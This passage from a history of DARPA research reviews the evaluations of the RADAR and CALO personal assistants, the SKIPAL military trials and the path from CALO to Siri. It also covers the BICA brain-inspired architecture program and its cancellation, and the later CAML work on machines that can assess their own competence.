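In the version 1.1 test, RADAR with learning beat both RADAR without learning and ordinary tools, with p-values below 0.0001. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. RADAR without learning did not clearly beat ordinary tools. Steinfeld and colleagues describe all the differences as significant, but they give p < 0.088 for this one, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Learning accounted for about 78 percent of the improvement over ordinary tools, mostly in making the schedule and publishing it on the website.

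Only 28 percent of the volunteers using RADAR with learning wrote the briefing, compared with 56 percent of those using RADAR without learning. Volunteers also found the ordinary tools easier to use than either version of RADAR. The interface was a known weakness at that stage. After later tests, Freed and colleagues reported that RADAR's users had a much better experience than people using ordinary tools.

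The comparison with ordinary tools is also weakened by differences in timing and scoring. The team tested the volunteers who used those tools in the fall of 2005 and the RADAR volunteers the following spring, and different people scored the two groups. The comparison between the two versions of RADAR, which is the one that isolates the effect of learning, avoids this problem.

The two papers give different figures for the second year. In the later paper, the groups are smaller and ordinary tools score about 0.1 lower, but RADAR with learning scores almost the same. The team ran several rounds of tests that year, so the papers probably report different rounds. RADAR's overall gain over ordinary software is 0.126 in one paper and 0.228 in the other. The gain from learning varies much less, with one paper reporting 0.099 and the other 0.121.

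In the third year, each participant in another group had ordinary tools and a human assistant, one of ten members of the experiment team, who shared the work and reminded them of urgent tasks. RADAR with learning easily beat this group (p < 0.0001), a result the team had not planned to reach until the fourth year. RADAR without learning scored about the same as the human assistants. Learning contributed 41 percent more than the year before, a significant increase (p < 0.0034), while RADAR without learning had not improved significantly. But the human assistants had only just been paired with the people they helped, so the test does not show that RADAR would beat an assistant who had worked for the same person for years.

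By August 2008 RADAR also had a component that watched experts work and then advised the user which task to do next and which to skip. Faulring and colleagues tested RADAR with volunteers, whose mean score was 0.754 with all of its learning, 0.706 with everything except this adviser, and 0.550 with no learning. The scores differed across the three groups (analysis of variance, F(2,76) = 83.7, p < 0.0001), and a follow-up test found that each group differed from the other two. The adviser helped the weakest volunteers most. It reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 0.063 to 0.035, and the very low scores disappeared.

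These are good experiments by the standards of the time. Roughly 400 people took part in the four major tests, and the result for learning held up each time with new emails. However, the volunteers did not train the copy of RADAR they used. Junior team members had trained version 1.1, and for the 2008 test RADAR observed experts doing the same two-hour job with three other sets of emails. The tests therefore show that software can pass on experienced people's knowledge of a job to beginners, which is valuable, perhaps more so to an army that keeps rotating its staff than to an office where people stay for years. They do not show that RADAR could adapt to one person's habits, as a *personalized* assistant was supposed to.

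### CALO's yearly test

CALO came closer to testing long-term use, but over a much shorter period than months or years. Both PAL teams had to pass an annual "Go/No-Go" test to continue. According to *DARPA's Impact on AI*, the test measured how much the integrated assistant's performance improved after a week of learning.

In a week, an assistant can learn which project a colleague works on or what time someone likes to hold meetings, but not habits that appear once a month, such as preparing a report. The rule gave the teams a reason to favor whatever would show a gain within days. Brachman and Gunning, who had run the office and the program, wrote in the same article that working to pass the tests was "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", though they thought the pressure also led to new insights.

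Researchers from the project first discussed their attempt to measure CALO's learning in *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), years after the program ended. The central problem they describe is that they needed a lot of data from real users to evaluate an adaptive assistant, but could not easily get it without a finished system that people used every day. RADAR's team had avoided this problem by inventing a conference and hiring people to run it. CALO was supposed to help its users with their own work, which made the test more realistic but much harder to control.

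Some project members, including Cheyer, did use the full system daily. Cheyer revised it based on what he found, and his experience led to CALO Express, a lighter version for Microsoft Office users.

### Military trials

In PAL's third year, SRI began looking for military uses. A DARPA slide lists four systems for commanders and their staffs: the Army's Command Post of the Future, the Navy's CFn, an Air Force tool for air tasking orders, and SKIWeb at US Strategic Command. Brachman and his coauthors write that the speech and gesture interface, which developers had earlier dropped from the Command Post of the Future, was ready for real use only with PAL.

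The Navy put RADAR's email technology into operation in a maintenance system for F/A-18 fighters, where it sorted fault reports. In a test on more than 6,500 reports, it reached an F1 score of 0.84 for identifying the kind of work needed and 0.72 for assigning priority on a five-point scale. F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of correct answers it finds, and its maximum is 1.

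The most detailed results come from SKIWeb, a website on the military's secret network where more than 25,000 users shared news and status reports. Tether and General Cartwright, the head of Strategic Command, chose it for a trial in early 2007. Readers were missing important items among the irrelevant ones, so the team built SKIPAL, which used PAL technology to learn what each person wanted to read. *SKIPAL Phase 2 Final Technical Report* (Deans, Keifer and colleagues, 2009) and *SKIPAL* (Lange, Lai and colleagues, 2010) describe the trials. People who built the system helped write both.

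They measured the quality of its rankings by the area under a curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen relevant item above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing scores 0.5. In April 2008, 16 users marked the irrelevant items on a list each working day. The average AUC was 0.520, and for many users the system did no better than chance. The team had based the system's recommendations on iLink, a PAL program for finding experts in social networks, which suited the job poorly. They replaced iLink with a simpler program that learned which words appeared in the items a person liked or disliked.

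In the next trial, which began in August, users worked at their own desks and answered occasional questions about single items. The average AUC rose to 0.669. That figure includes a test account that was not officially part of the experiment and scored 0.155. Without it, the average for the twelve users with enough data is about 0.71. Seven of them scored more than two standard errors above chance, and the other five users' differences from chance could be luck.

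The evidence that SKIPAL got better with use is weaker. The quality of its recommendations stayed roughly flat from week to week, and Deans and colleagues concede that they could conclude little about the rate of learning. A third trial, from November, gave better results but from fewer answers, about 500 in ten weeks compared with over 1,300 in the previous eight. Users who liked the system may have been more likely to keep answering.

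Lange and colleagues report that Strategic Command was satisfied enough to request money to make SKIPAL's functions a permanent part of SKIWeb. The trials differed greatly from DARPA's original military purpose, though. They measured whether officers and analysts saw relevant news, and nobody tested whether a command center could manage with fewer people. The part of CALO most likely to replace staff work was its task assistant, which could create, automate and delegate lists of tasks, but the team judged it inappropriate for SKIWeb and left it out.

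### From CALO to Siri

The abstract of *DARPA's Impact on AI* credits PAL with having "produced Apple's Siri". SRI used its work on CALO to develop an assistant for the iPhone and spun out a company, Siri, in 2007. Cheyer moved from CALO to the company, which built its technology on Active Ontologies, a toolkit for assembling assistants that he and his colleagues had created during the CALO project. The name also seems to be linked to CALO, whose desktop program was called IRIS, which is Siri backwards. The company released a free app in 2010, Apple bought the company soon afterward, and Siri became part of the iPhone 4S.

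The 2010 app left out most of CALO. It took a request in ordinary language, such as for a restaurant table or a taxi, and passed it to a suitable web service. It did not transcribe meetings, draft presentations, or collect the papers for Tuesday afternoon. Most importantly, it did not learn new tasks by watching its user. Developers used Active Ontologies to define in advance what the assistant could talk about and do, whereas Cheyer describes CALO's goal as an assistant that would learn every day "rather than being preprogrammed" for a fixed set of actions.

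"Produced" is therefore too strong, and "led to", which the article uses elsewhere, is about right. DARPA paid for the people, the toolkit and several years of experience in combining language with action. SRI and later Apple paid to turn a small part of that work into a product. Cheyer believes today's assistants would not exist without DARPA's support. He is well placed to know about Siri, although he had a stake in its success. His claim is harder to support for assistants that other companies built.

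### Personal agents in 2026

The personal agents of 2026 do much of the office work that PAL's designers had in mind. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes OpenAI's agents, called Dots, which can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. RADAR, by comparison, recognized eight kinds of task in email and had to leave the final click to the user. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive as saying that the company's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks.

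PAL's researchers expected an assistant to start with modest abilities and become competent on the job. The large models behind current agents instead acquire most of their abilities in training, before they have a user. An agent can then use saved notes and the contents of connected accounts to fit its work to one person, which covers part of what PAL meant by personalization. But PAL set out to build assistants that could learn new skills from months of working with a user, which is harder than looking up that user's preferences.

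## The brain-based program BICA and later work on machine self-knowledge

Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) was IPTO's attempt to design software modeled on the whole human mind and brain. Research teams drew up designs in 2005 and 2006, but DARPA cancelled the program before anyone built a complete system. A team at George Mason University worked out in some detail how software could represent its own thoughts. DARPA returned to machine self-knowledge in 2019 with CAML, a program on learning systems that can assess their own competence.

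### The aims of BICA

BICA's teams had to start from theories of how people think and turn them into a software design, while PAL's teams could use any method that helped a person get through office work. David Gunning managed both programs.

*DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program* (Allbright, 2005), a mailing list post from that August, reproduces part of the call for proposals. In the call, DARPA credited traditional AI with many achievements but said it had "fallen short of the grand vision of integrated, versatile, intelligent systems". DARPA believed that fifteen years of intensive neuroscience had made it feasible to base an architecture on the brain. Brachman's 2002 sketch had no specific link to brain research, and BICA funded work to develop one.

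DARPA wanted theories that covered as many mental activities as possible. An appendix to the call, described in the blog post *Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA)* (2009), listed about 400 functions of the human brain, including imprinting, frustration, learning about tastes and "combinatorial creativity".

People in the program described its goal differently. Randall O'Reilly of the University of Colorado, who led one of the teams, said in Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* that the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". Gunning was more careful in the same article, saying he wanted systems that imitated human processing to do specific jobs well and could apply what they learned to similar situations, but not computers with a person's general knowledge. The call was closer to O'Reilly's view, since its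 ultimate goal was models that would approach human performance in a wide range of situations.

The first phase began in October 2005, and DARPA expected it to last until November 2006. Its budget was about $9.5 million, according to Coughlin's 2007 Star-Ledger article, *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*. Fifteen universities, companies and laboratories took part, including MIT, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Rutgers. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* reports eight teams. The teams had to produce designs and theories. Building and testing a complete system would come in a second phase.

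### The George Mason architecture

De Jong, Samsonovich and Ascoli called their design "self-aware". In their final report to the government, *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (2008), they argue that a program needs a notion of self to keep learning as people do.

The basic unit of knowledge in the design is the schema, a general concept or rule. "Gas station", "to the right of" and "yield to the car on the right" can all be schemas. Each is a small graph whose nodes refer to other schemas or to built-in functions. To use a schema, the program copies it into working memory and links the copy to the current situation, for example by connecting "car" to the car in view. It then checks whether the schema's conditions hold. If they do, it may carry out the schema.

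A mental state is a group of these copies that share one perspective, meaning one subject at one time and place. Each state has a label, such as I-Now, I-Next or I-Goal, that determines how the program treats its contents. A full tank in I-Now is something the agent believes it has, while a full tank in I-Goal is something it wants. The program can also create states for other people, such as Boss-Now for what the boss is thinking.

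George Mason University's *BICA Project* defines the self as "an imaginary abstraction", the subject to which the program attributes its experiences, distinct from both the software and the robot's body. The program has a token for "I" and a set of rules, the self axioms, that correspond to the agent's basic beliefs about itself, but it stores no description of the self. The programmers write these rules into the low-level code that runs the architecture, so the agent cannot revise them as it could an ordinary belief.

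De Jong and his coauthors illustrate the design with a scene. An agent has driven its boss around a virtual city. The boss gets out, tells the agent to go home and fill the tank, and mentions taking a train. The agent's built-in highest goal is to make the boss happy.

1. The agent hears the words in I-Now, identifies the speaker and creates Boss-Now to hold what the boss has just expressed.
2. It simulates what the boss wants and will do next, in Boss-Goal and Boss-Next. The boss wants to take a train, and so has to get to the station somehow.
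3. It forms three ideas. Two are the instructions, to go home and to fill the tank. The third, which nobody asked for, is to offer a ride.
4. It elaborates each idea in an imagined state. Filling the tank has no location at first, but the agent associates it with a gas pump and the pump with a gas station, and it knows of only one in the city.
5. It arranges the states into a plan, says "OK" and offers the ride.
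6. I-Now becomes I-Previous, and part of I-Next becomes the new I-Now. The boss prefers to walk, so the agent drops that branch of the plan and says goodbye.

States that leave working memory go into episodic memory. The agent therefore remembers what it believed and intended as well as what happened, and could later look back and change how it makes decisions. The same mechanism would help it reason about other people's past thoughts. In another of the team's examples, a surveillance agent remembers seeing a suspect drive away from the site of a crime ten minutes before the crime happened, which looks like an alibi. The agent then recalls a traffic jam on the road toward the site, simulates the suspect's thinking, and realizes that the suspect may have been taking a detour.

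The agent also needs a way to decide which memories and goals matter. The team proposed "cognitive maps" that place related ideas near one another, and tested part of this proposal on dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms. When they positioned the words according to these relations, the main dimension that emerged ran from good to bad, the next from calming to exciting, and the third from constrained to free. The result held across three languages, but it describes how words are related and doesn't establish whether an agent can acquire values of its own.

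In a complete BICA system, this architecture would have monitored everything the other components did and could have guided or vetoed their actions, especially when they got stuck. Brachman gave reflective processes a similar job, but De Jong and colleagues were much more specific than he was about what such a process would track.

The evidence that the design worked is thin. The team programmed a prototype of the core components and made films of it running, but their report doesn't include the prototype's scores on any of the tests they proposed. The scene with the boss is an illustration of the design, not an experimental result. In it, the agent is assumed to understand ordinary speech and to know that rail passengers have to reach a station. The team expected other components to handle language. Keeping the boss's thoughts separate from the agent's own is probably easier than correctly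 working out what the boss said and wants.

### A design based on brain areas

O'Reilly's team based its design on the brain instead. The team had been building computer models of three brain areas for fifteen years, and under BICA it set out to join them into one architecture. The model of the posterior cortex, the rear part of the brain's outer layer, could recognize 100 everyday objects despite changes in size, rotation and position. The model of the hippocampus performed memory tasks such as recognition and recall. The model of the prefrontal cortex handled tests of mental control, including one in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning.

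These models had already produced measurable results, an advantage over George Mason's more abstract design, but each had performed only tasks that psychologists associate with its own area of the brain. O'Reilly expected major progress over the next five to ten years "just by gluing these existing models together", though the history of Strategic Computing is a reason to doubt that combining them would be so simple. George Mason's team, by contrast, had a plan for how thoughts would fit together, but had linked its parts to brain regions only by function and left the neurons for later.

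### The Cognitive Decathlon

BICA needed a way to compare such different designs. George Mason's team suggested several tests, including one for self-awareness. In this test, a player has to leave a maze by an exit on the left or right while a guard moves behind a glass wall. Both step at the same time, so a player who learns to predict the guard can get to an exit first. From halfway through the game, the player's reflection replaces the guard in some rounds, and the two look identical. The player can't outwit the reflection but doesn't need to, because it doesn't block the exit. Players know there is a second situation but not what it is. In a preliminary study, most undergraduates learned to handle both within 10 to 20 rounds.

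A program could pass without a model of itself by counting how often the figure's steps matched its own. De Jong and colleagues saw the general problem and wanted evaluators to look inside an architecture to find out how it had solved a test.

The program's main test was the Cognitive Decathlon, which had 23 tasks despite its name. Mueller, in *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008), describes it as a more practical version of Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. Mueller worked for Klein Associates, one of the organizations in BICA, and helped design the test. The agent would have a body, either a robot or a figure in a realistic virtual world, and would be judged against a typical two-year-old child.

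| Category | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 4 | Decide whether two objects are the same when one is rotated |
| Search and navigation | 5 | Visit every target light in a room by an efficient route |
| Manual control and learning | 5 | Work out what a demonstrator is trying to do, then do it |
| Knowledge learning | 2 | Remember whether a group of objects appeared in this room before |
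| Language and concepts | 5 | Learn that "the cat chased the dog" differs from the reverse |
| Simple motor control | 2 | Follow a moving object smoothly with the eyes |

At first an agent would only have to be competent. Later it would also have to reproduce well-established patterns in human behavior, including some weaknesses. In one task, the agent would have to visit every light. The number of possible routes grows so fast with the number of lights that a program that checks them all soon runs out of time. People find routes only about 5 percent longer than the shortest, and the time they need rises in proportion to the number of stops. An agent would get most of its credit for reaching all the lights, and some for performing as people do. When searching boxes for a hidden light, it should look in the same box twice about as often as people do.

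Mueller gives two good reasons for wanting a program to make human mistakes. An agent that stands in for a person in military training should fail the way a person would, and similar errors are some evidence that a program is organized like a brain. Gunning said he wanted software that just does a job. Neither reason applies to such software, and a human mistake, such as checking the same box twice, would make a search robot worse at its job.

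The Decathlon was one of three kinds of test. The designers added a second kind, made up of complex scenarios, so that a team could not pass with a bundle of small special-purpose programs. The third kind assessed how closely each system's computations resembled the brain's.

In *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* (2008), Simpson and Twardy compared the 23 tasks with a standard theory that divides human intelligence into ten broad abilities. They recommended more tests of five of them: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, reading and writing, knowledge of numbers, processing speed and reaction time. The gaps in reading and arithmetic matter little if the standard is a two-year-old. Simpson and Twardy thought only a couple of the tasks tested reasoning about unfamiliar problems at all, and this gap is more serious because coping with such problems was a main purpose of the program.

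The Decathlon also had little to do with self-knowledge, and a system could have won it without knowing what it was doing in IPTO's sense. An agent had to remember which boxes it had already searched, but no task required it to predict whether it would succeed or to recognize that a job was beyond its abilities.

In February 2006 DARPA still planned to use the Decathlon to compare brain-inspired learning with traditional AI, according to the Department of Defense's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2006). That comparison never took place. Mueller wrote two years later that nobody had yet used the test on an embodied agent. *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon* (2010) describes a version of some of the tasks written in PEBL, a programming language for psychology experiments. It focuses on skills where people behave differently from common AI methods.

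### The cancellation

The second phase would have lasted five years and cost $50 million to $100 million. Participants heard rumors in late 2006 that DARPA had dropped it. Coughlin announced the decision on March 15, 2007, quoting an email from Gunning: "DARPA has decided to not pursue BICA phase 2." DARPA had also canceled ACIP, IPTO's program on hardware for cognitive systems.

That August, Route Fifty reported that the second phase was "now under way" and that DARPA was seeking proposals. This was almost certainly a mistake. Coughlin had noticed in March that DARPA's website still invited proposals for the next phase, and Route Fifty probably relied on that outdated page. The Department of Defense had described all of BICA's listed work in the past tense in its February 2007 budget, and Mueller confirms that the later phases received no funding.

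DARPA's spokeswoman, Jan Walker, cited "changing priorities", almost the same words she had used three years earlier to explain the end of LifeLog. She added that DARPA reviewed its programs every 18 months and based its decisions on technical progress and available resources, but did not say which had counted against BICA.

DARPA never said that it ended BICA because the program was too ambitious, though this is a common explanation. The blog post *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007) mentioned speculation that this was the reason the day after Coughlin's article, and by 2009 Wikipedia was repeating it. The idea may go back to Mark Gluck, a neuroscientist at Rutgers, who told Coughlin only that it was "hard to know at the outset if it was too ambitious". Ambition alone evidently did not deter DARPA, because in 2009 it invited researchers to join an arguably more ambitious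 program. This program, Physical Intelligence, aimed to explain intelligence as a physical phenomenon and demonstrate it in electronic and chemical systems.

An anonymous commenter on the blog post *DARPA's Physical Intelligence Program* (2009), who said they had seen the BICA work from the inside, recalled teams that spent more time undermining their competitors than discussing theory. The commenter said DARPA's managers eventually realized that the idea was not yet feasible. This account cannot be verified, and other participants remembered the program quite differently. Coughlin found that they were sorry to lose a rare chance to work with people from other fields. O'Reilly called the decision "pretty devastating", but conceded that progress would have been hard to measure, a real handicap at an agency that reviewed its programs so often.

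The budget provides some better evidence, and it suggests that BICA did not end for lack of money. Congress had cut cognitive computing in both 2006 and 2007, but the group of learning programs that included BICA was still due to receive $33.1 million in 2007, exactly what DARPA had planned a year earlier, and $36.6 million in 2008. PAL survived a cut from a planned $63 million to $33 million for 2007. BICA's second phase would have needed $10 million to $20 million a year. DARPA apparently had that money and gave it to two other programs in the group, Real-World Learning and Integrated Learning.

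ACIP's case is similar. In simulations, its first phase met the goal of improving performance by more than a factor of 100, so technical failure is an unlikely reason for its end. DARPA had planned to spend $19 million on it in 2007, but reduced this to $10.8 million and then to nothing. Meanwhile, it was preparing to move PAL's technology into military command systems. "Changing priorities" therefore seems to have been a true but incomplete explanation. DARPA kept the programs closer to military use and gave up those meant to build new foundations. Critics at the time suspected a similar shift across the agency, though Kei Koizumi, a budget analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told Coughlin he had seen no convincing data for it.

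The decision fits poorly with what Tether was saying in an interview, that computers were approaching the density of a human brain and that "What we're missing is the architecture." IPTO had started BICA to find such an architecture. The interview is quoted in *Why was Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) scrapped?* (2007), a blog post whose title confuses the agency with the program.

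### From BICA to competency-aware learning

Research on BICA continued after its funding ended. In 2008, the society that Brachman had once led as president held a symposium on the topic, which Samsonovich and Mueller introduced in *Toward a Growing Computational Replica of the Human Mind*. They argued that engineers who automate one human ability after another will produce expensive solutions to narrow problems. They wanted to find a "critical mass" of abilities from which a system could set its own learning goals and develop the rest at little cost. They did not specify what the critical mass was, and made it a question for the first discussion panel.

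HRL Laboratories, another participant in BICA, turned to hardware. Nanowerk (2008) reported that HRL was going to build electronic circuits modeled on those of the cortex, with an eventual goal of 100 million artificial neurons and a trillion connections.

DARPA merged IPTO into a new Information Innovation Office in 2010, ending the office's second life after eight years.

DARPA returned to the problem of self-knowledge in 2019 with Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), this time for systems that had learned their skills from data. DARPA's *CAML* explains that such systems can perform well in conditions like those they trained in, but cannot tell a user how complete their training was for a given task or how likely they are to succeed. CAML's researchers were to develop systems that knew what they had learned, under what conditions they had learned it, what strategies they used as a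 result, and where those strategies applied.

Suppose a robot has learned to drive on dry roads in daylight, and its commander wants to send it out at night in the rain. An ordinary system would start the mission and might crash. A competency-aware system would report beforehand that its training did not cover these conditions, so the commander could send another vehicle or have a person drive. DARPA wanted this information to help people choose machines for a mission and decide how much independence to give them.

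This is a narrower kind of self-knowledge than George Mason's team had in mind. The robot needs only an accurate estimate of what it can do, not a concept of "I" or a record of its past intentions. This is easier to test, because an evaluator can compare the robot's predictions with its results. If it predicts a 90 percent chance of success on each of a hundred trips, it should complete about ninety.

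DARPA presents CAML as an answer to a weakness of machine learning, not as a continuation of IPTO's work, but the program addresses a question that Gunning had listed as open in 2004, how a system can know what it doesn't know. DARPA now lists CAML as complete. Its description covers the program's aims but not its results, so it is evidence that the problem was still unsolved in 2019, but not that CAML solved it.
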